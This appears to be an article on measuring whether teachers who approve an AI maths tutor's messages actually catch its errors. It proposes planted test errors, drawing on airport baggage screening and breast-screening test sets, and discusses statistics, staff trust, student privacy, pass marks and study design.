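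The formulas fail when a rate is 0% or 100%. Wixted's correction counts zero errors as half an error, so no false alarms in 300 messages becomes 0.5/300, and 50 catches out of 50 becomes 49.5/50. The formulas also assume that teachers' impressions of faulty messages vary as much as their impressions of sound ones. This is often untrue, so *d*′ is best used to compare the same teachers over time.

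### When teachers recognise the planted errors

The test fails if teachers learn what planted errors look like. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 airport officers rated 600 X-ray images with planted threats and considered about a third of them unrealistic. Some items lay at odd angles or seemed to pass through other objects. Others looked convincing but were placed implausibly, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images were much more common when the system put the item among loose belongings in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

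A planted hint can be unrealistic because its style is wrong or because it contains a mistake this AI tutor would never make, such as claiming that 2 + 2 = 5. Using the tutor's own past mistakes helps with both problems, as long as the planted hint fits the conversation. The software also shouldn't reveal the error through a delay or a flicker.

Teachers may also recognise planted errors they have seen before. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend a large library of items that represent what officers need to find. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. A school that replaces its easiest errors in this way should keep some errors of known difficulty in every round. Otherwise, a lower detection rate caused by harder errors will look like a decline in checking.

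Planted errors can be informative even when they are imperfect. Buser and colleagues compared officers' scores on false images with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who did better on the false images were more likely to pass the covert tests. But officers caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the false images. A school should expect the same gap, so a catch rate of 90% on planted errors does not mean teachers catch 90% of the AI's own errors.

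### Planting changes what it measures

Planted errors also make teachers more watchful. If an AI tutor errs once in 1,000 messages, planting errors in 3% of the queue makes errors about 30 times as common. People find common targets more easily than rare ones, so the measured catch rate will probably be higher than the rate without planted errors.

This does little harm if the school plants errors all year, because the extra watchfulness also protects students. It becomes misleading if the company plants errors for two weeks before a contract review and then stops. The rate of planted errors should also stay constant, because a change in the rate could look like a change in the teachers. A large company can disturb the work less by planting one error in every 500 messages. It would need 25,000 messages a month to reach 50 planted errors, which is about what 13 teachers handle if each reviews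 480 drafts a week.

Feedback can also mislead. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who see threats only as false images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no false image. A teacher who questions a hint and then reads "this was not a planted error" could draw the same conclusion, so the message should add that the hint may still be wrong.

### Trust, discipline and children's words

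Planting errors deceives teachers, if only briefly. The ICO lists "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are deliberately given misleading information, among its options for checking that human review is meaningful. Teachers who discover such a test by accident may reasonably feel that their employer is trying to trap them. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, officers knew that the false images were used to monitor their performance. A school can likewise tell teachers in advance that it will plant errors and how it will use the results, keeping only the timing secret.

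Trust depends even more on what happens to low scorers. EU rules require airport officers who fall below a minimum detection rate to get extra training and pass a test before they return to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise officers based on their scores. Penalising teachers for low scores would give them a reason to mark every doubtful draft as wrong or to warn colleagues about planted errors, and either would spoil the test.

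UK breast screening uses a gentler model. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*, describe PERFORMS, a compulsory scheme that gives readers a set of 60 cases twice a year, with more cancers than usual, many of them difficult. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance*, call it self-assessment, because readers get their results to help them improve. The researchers asked readers for consent before matching their scores with their clinical records, and 582 agreed.

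Screening programmes need test sets because cancers are rare. According to *Look how far we have come*, an audit of ordinary clinical work can take several years to show whether a reader meets the national standard. Test scores are somewhat related to clinical performance. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of clinical results. Readers who detected many cancers in practice had higher test scores than readers who both detected few cancers and recalled many healthy women.

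PERFORMS can also address false alarms. In October 2021 the organisers offered an optional set of cases that concentrated on features that should not lead readers to recall a woman. Among 317 readers who also took the rounds before and after it, the recall rate fell. There was no comparison group, so the set may not have caused the fall. A school whose teachers have begun to "correct" hints that were already right could still try something similar.

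However, radiologists know when they are reading a test set, so it measures how well they find cancers when they expect them. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic. A school therefore needs planted errors to measure everyday checking, and an announced test set to find out whether teachers who miss those errors are able to recognise them.

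A fair policy might give individual results to the teacher and a coach, and only group results to managers. It needs an exception for a teacher who still misses most errors after about 200 planted ones and some extra training. The school should move that teacher to other work, because students rely on the checking. Staff should agree to these terms before the school plants the first error.

The test also exposes children's conversations to a second teacher, who has to read them. Faas and colleagues told students at the start of the course that tutors would review their chats for quality, let them opt out, removed names from the logs and published no student conversations. Removing names protects schoolchildren less well, because a child may mention a sibling, a street or a family problem. The second teacher should be someone the school already trusts with such information. If many people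 will see a test set, the school should rewrite the student's side of the conversation and keep only the mistake.

### Acting on a poor result

The pass mark should depend on how often the AI tutor is wrong. If a share *e* of its messages contains an error and the school will accept a share *T* reaching students, teachers need a catch rate of at least

1 − *T*/*e*

If an AI tutor makes errors in 2% of messages and the limit is 0.5%, teachers need to catch at least 75% of the errors. A tutor that makes errors in only 0.4% of messages meets the limit without any checking. The school should calculate this minimum separately for serious errors, which need a much lower limit.

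To meet a 75% minimum, a group must catch at least 38 of 50 planted errors, but a group with a true catch rate of exactly 75% would catch fewer than 38 about half the time. A result slightly below 38 is therefore a reason to look at the false alarms and test again the next month. If the group catches 30 or fewer, the school should act immediately, because a group with a true rate of 75% would score that low only about 1.4% of the time.

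| What the school finds | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers miss more errors when more chats are open | Too little time | Cut the load to the last level at which they passed |
| Teachers miss errors at any load but recognise them in an announced test set | Rare errors, or the influence of the draft | Change the arrangement, for example by having teachers name the misconception first |
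| Teachers miss the same kind of error in the queue and in the test set | They don't know how to recognise it | Retrain them with examples of that kind |
| Natural errors cluster in one topic or follow an update | The AI tutor has got worse there | Restrict the tutor to other topics until the supplier fixes it |
| The catch rate stays below the minimum after these changes | The oversight is nominal | Stop describing it as oversight |

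The school should change only one thing at a time, or it won't know what worked. It also has to protect students in the meantime. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready and agreeing how long it will stay in place while developers fix the system. In a school, the fallback could be the pre-written hints that students used before the AI tutor.

Schools will find the last row of the table the hardest to accept. Guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), treats evaluating a system's decisions as part of human oversight, and a teacher who clicks "approve" without reading hasn't evaluated anything. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiting manager only glances at low-scoring candidates before rejecting them, and the ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions. A maths hint is unlikely to have the same legal status as a hiring decision, but the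 same reasoning applies to what a school tells parents about teacher oversight.

A school that drops the label can still keep the AI tutor if its measured error rate is acceptable without a teacher, and tell parents that nobody checks the messages before students see them. If the error rate is too high, the school should withdraw the tutor or use it only where errors do little harm.

### The study still missing

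No published study of AI tutoring appears to have measured, month by month, what share of the AI's errors teachers catch. The LearnLM and Saarland studies were short and did not count the errors teachers missed. A better study would last a full school year and assign teachers at random.

A study could have four groups of teachers. Two would approve the AI tutor's drafts in the ordinary way, and two would name the student's misconception before seeing the draft. In each pair, one group would start supervising in September and the other in January, after tutoring without AI in the autumn. In February, the September starters would have five months of experience with the AI tutor and the January starters one month, at the same point in the school year. If oversight had declined only among the September starters, winter tiredness would not explain the decline.

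Every teacher would see about 50 planted errors a month from the first week of supervising, and a second teacher would re-review a blind sample of approved messages. To distinguish an 80% catch rate from a 70% one, the study would need 290 planted errors per group if all teachers were equally careful. They aren't, so the real number is higher. If differences between teachers account for 5% of the variation in whether an error gets caught, each group needs about 1,000 planted errors a month, which means 20 teachers per group, or 80 teachers for four groups.

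The researchers would also have to record every change to the AI tutor, since a new version could change how many errors it makes and how easy they are to spot. They could randomly assign some teachers to see planted errors all year and others to see them only in the first and last months. If the second group did much worse in the last month, the planted errors had probably been keeping the first group alert.

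Catch rates alone would not show whether supervision is worthwhile. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight: a person can take over when the AI fails, can detect its errors, or can work with it to do better than either would alone. The monthly tests cover error detection. To test the third standard, researchers would have to compare what students learn from supervised AI, from teachers alone and from the AI tutor without supervision. They could limit the unsupervised group to topics where the tutor's measured error rate is low, and keep a safeguarding alert running throughout.
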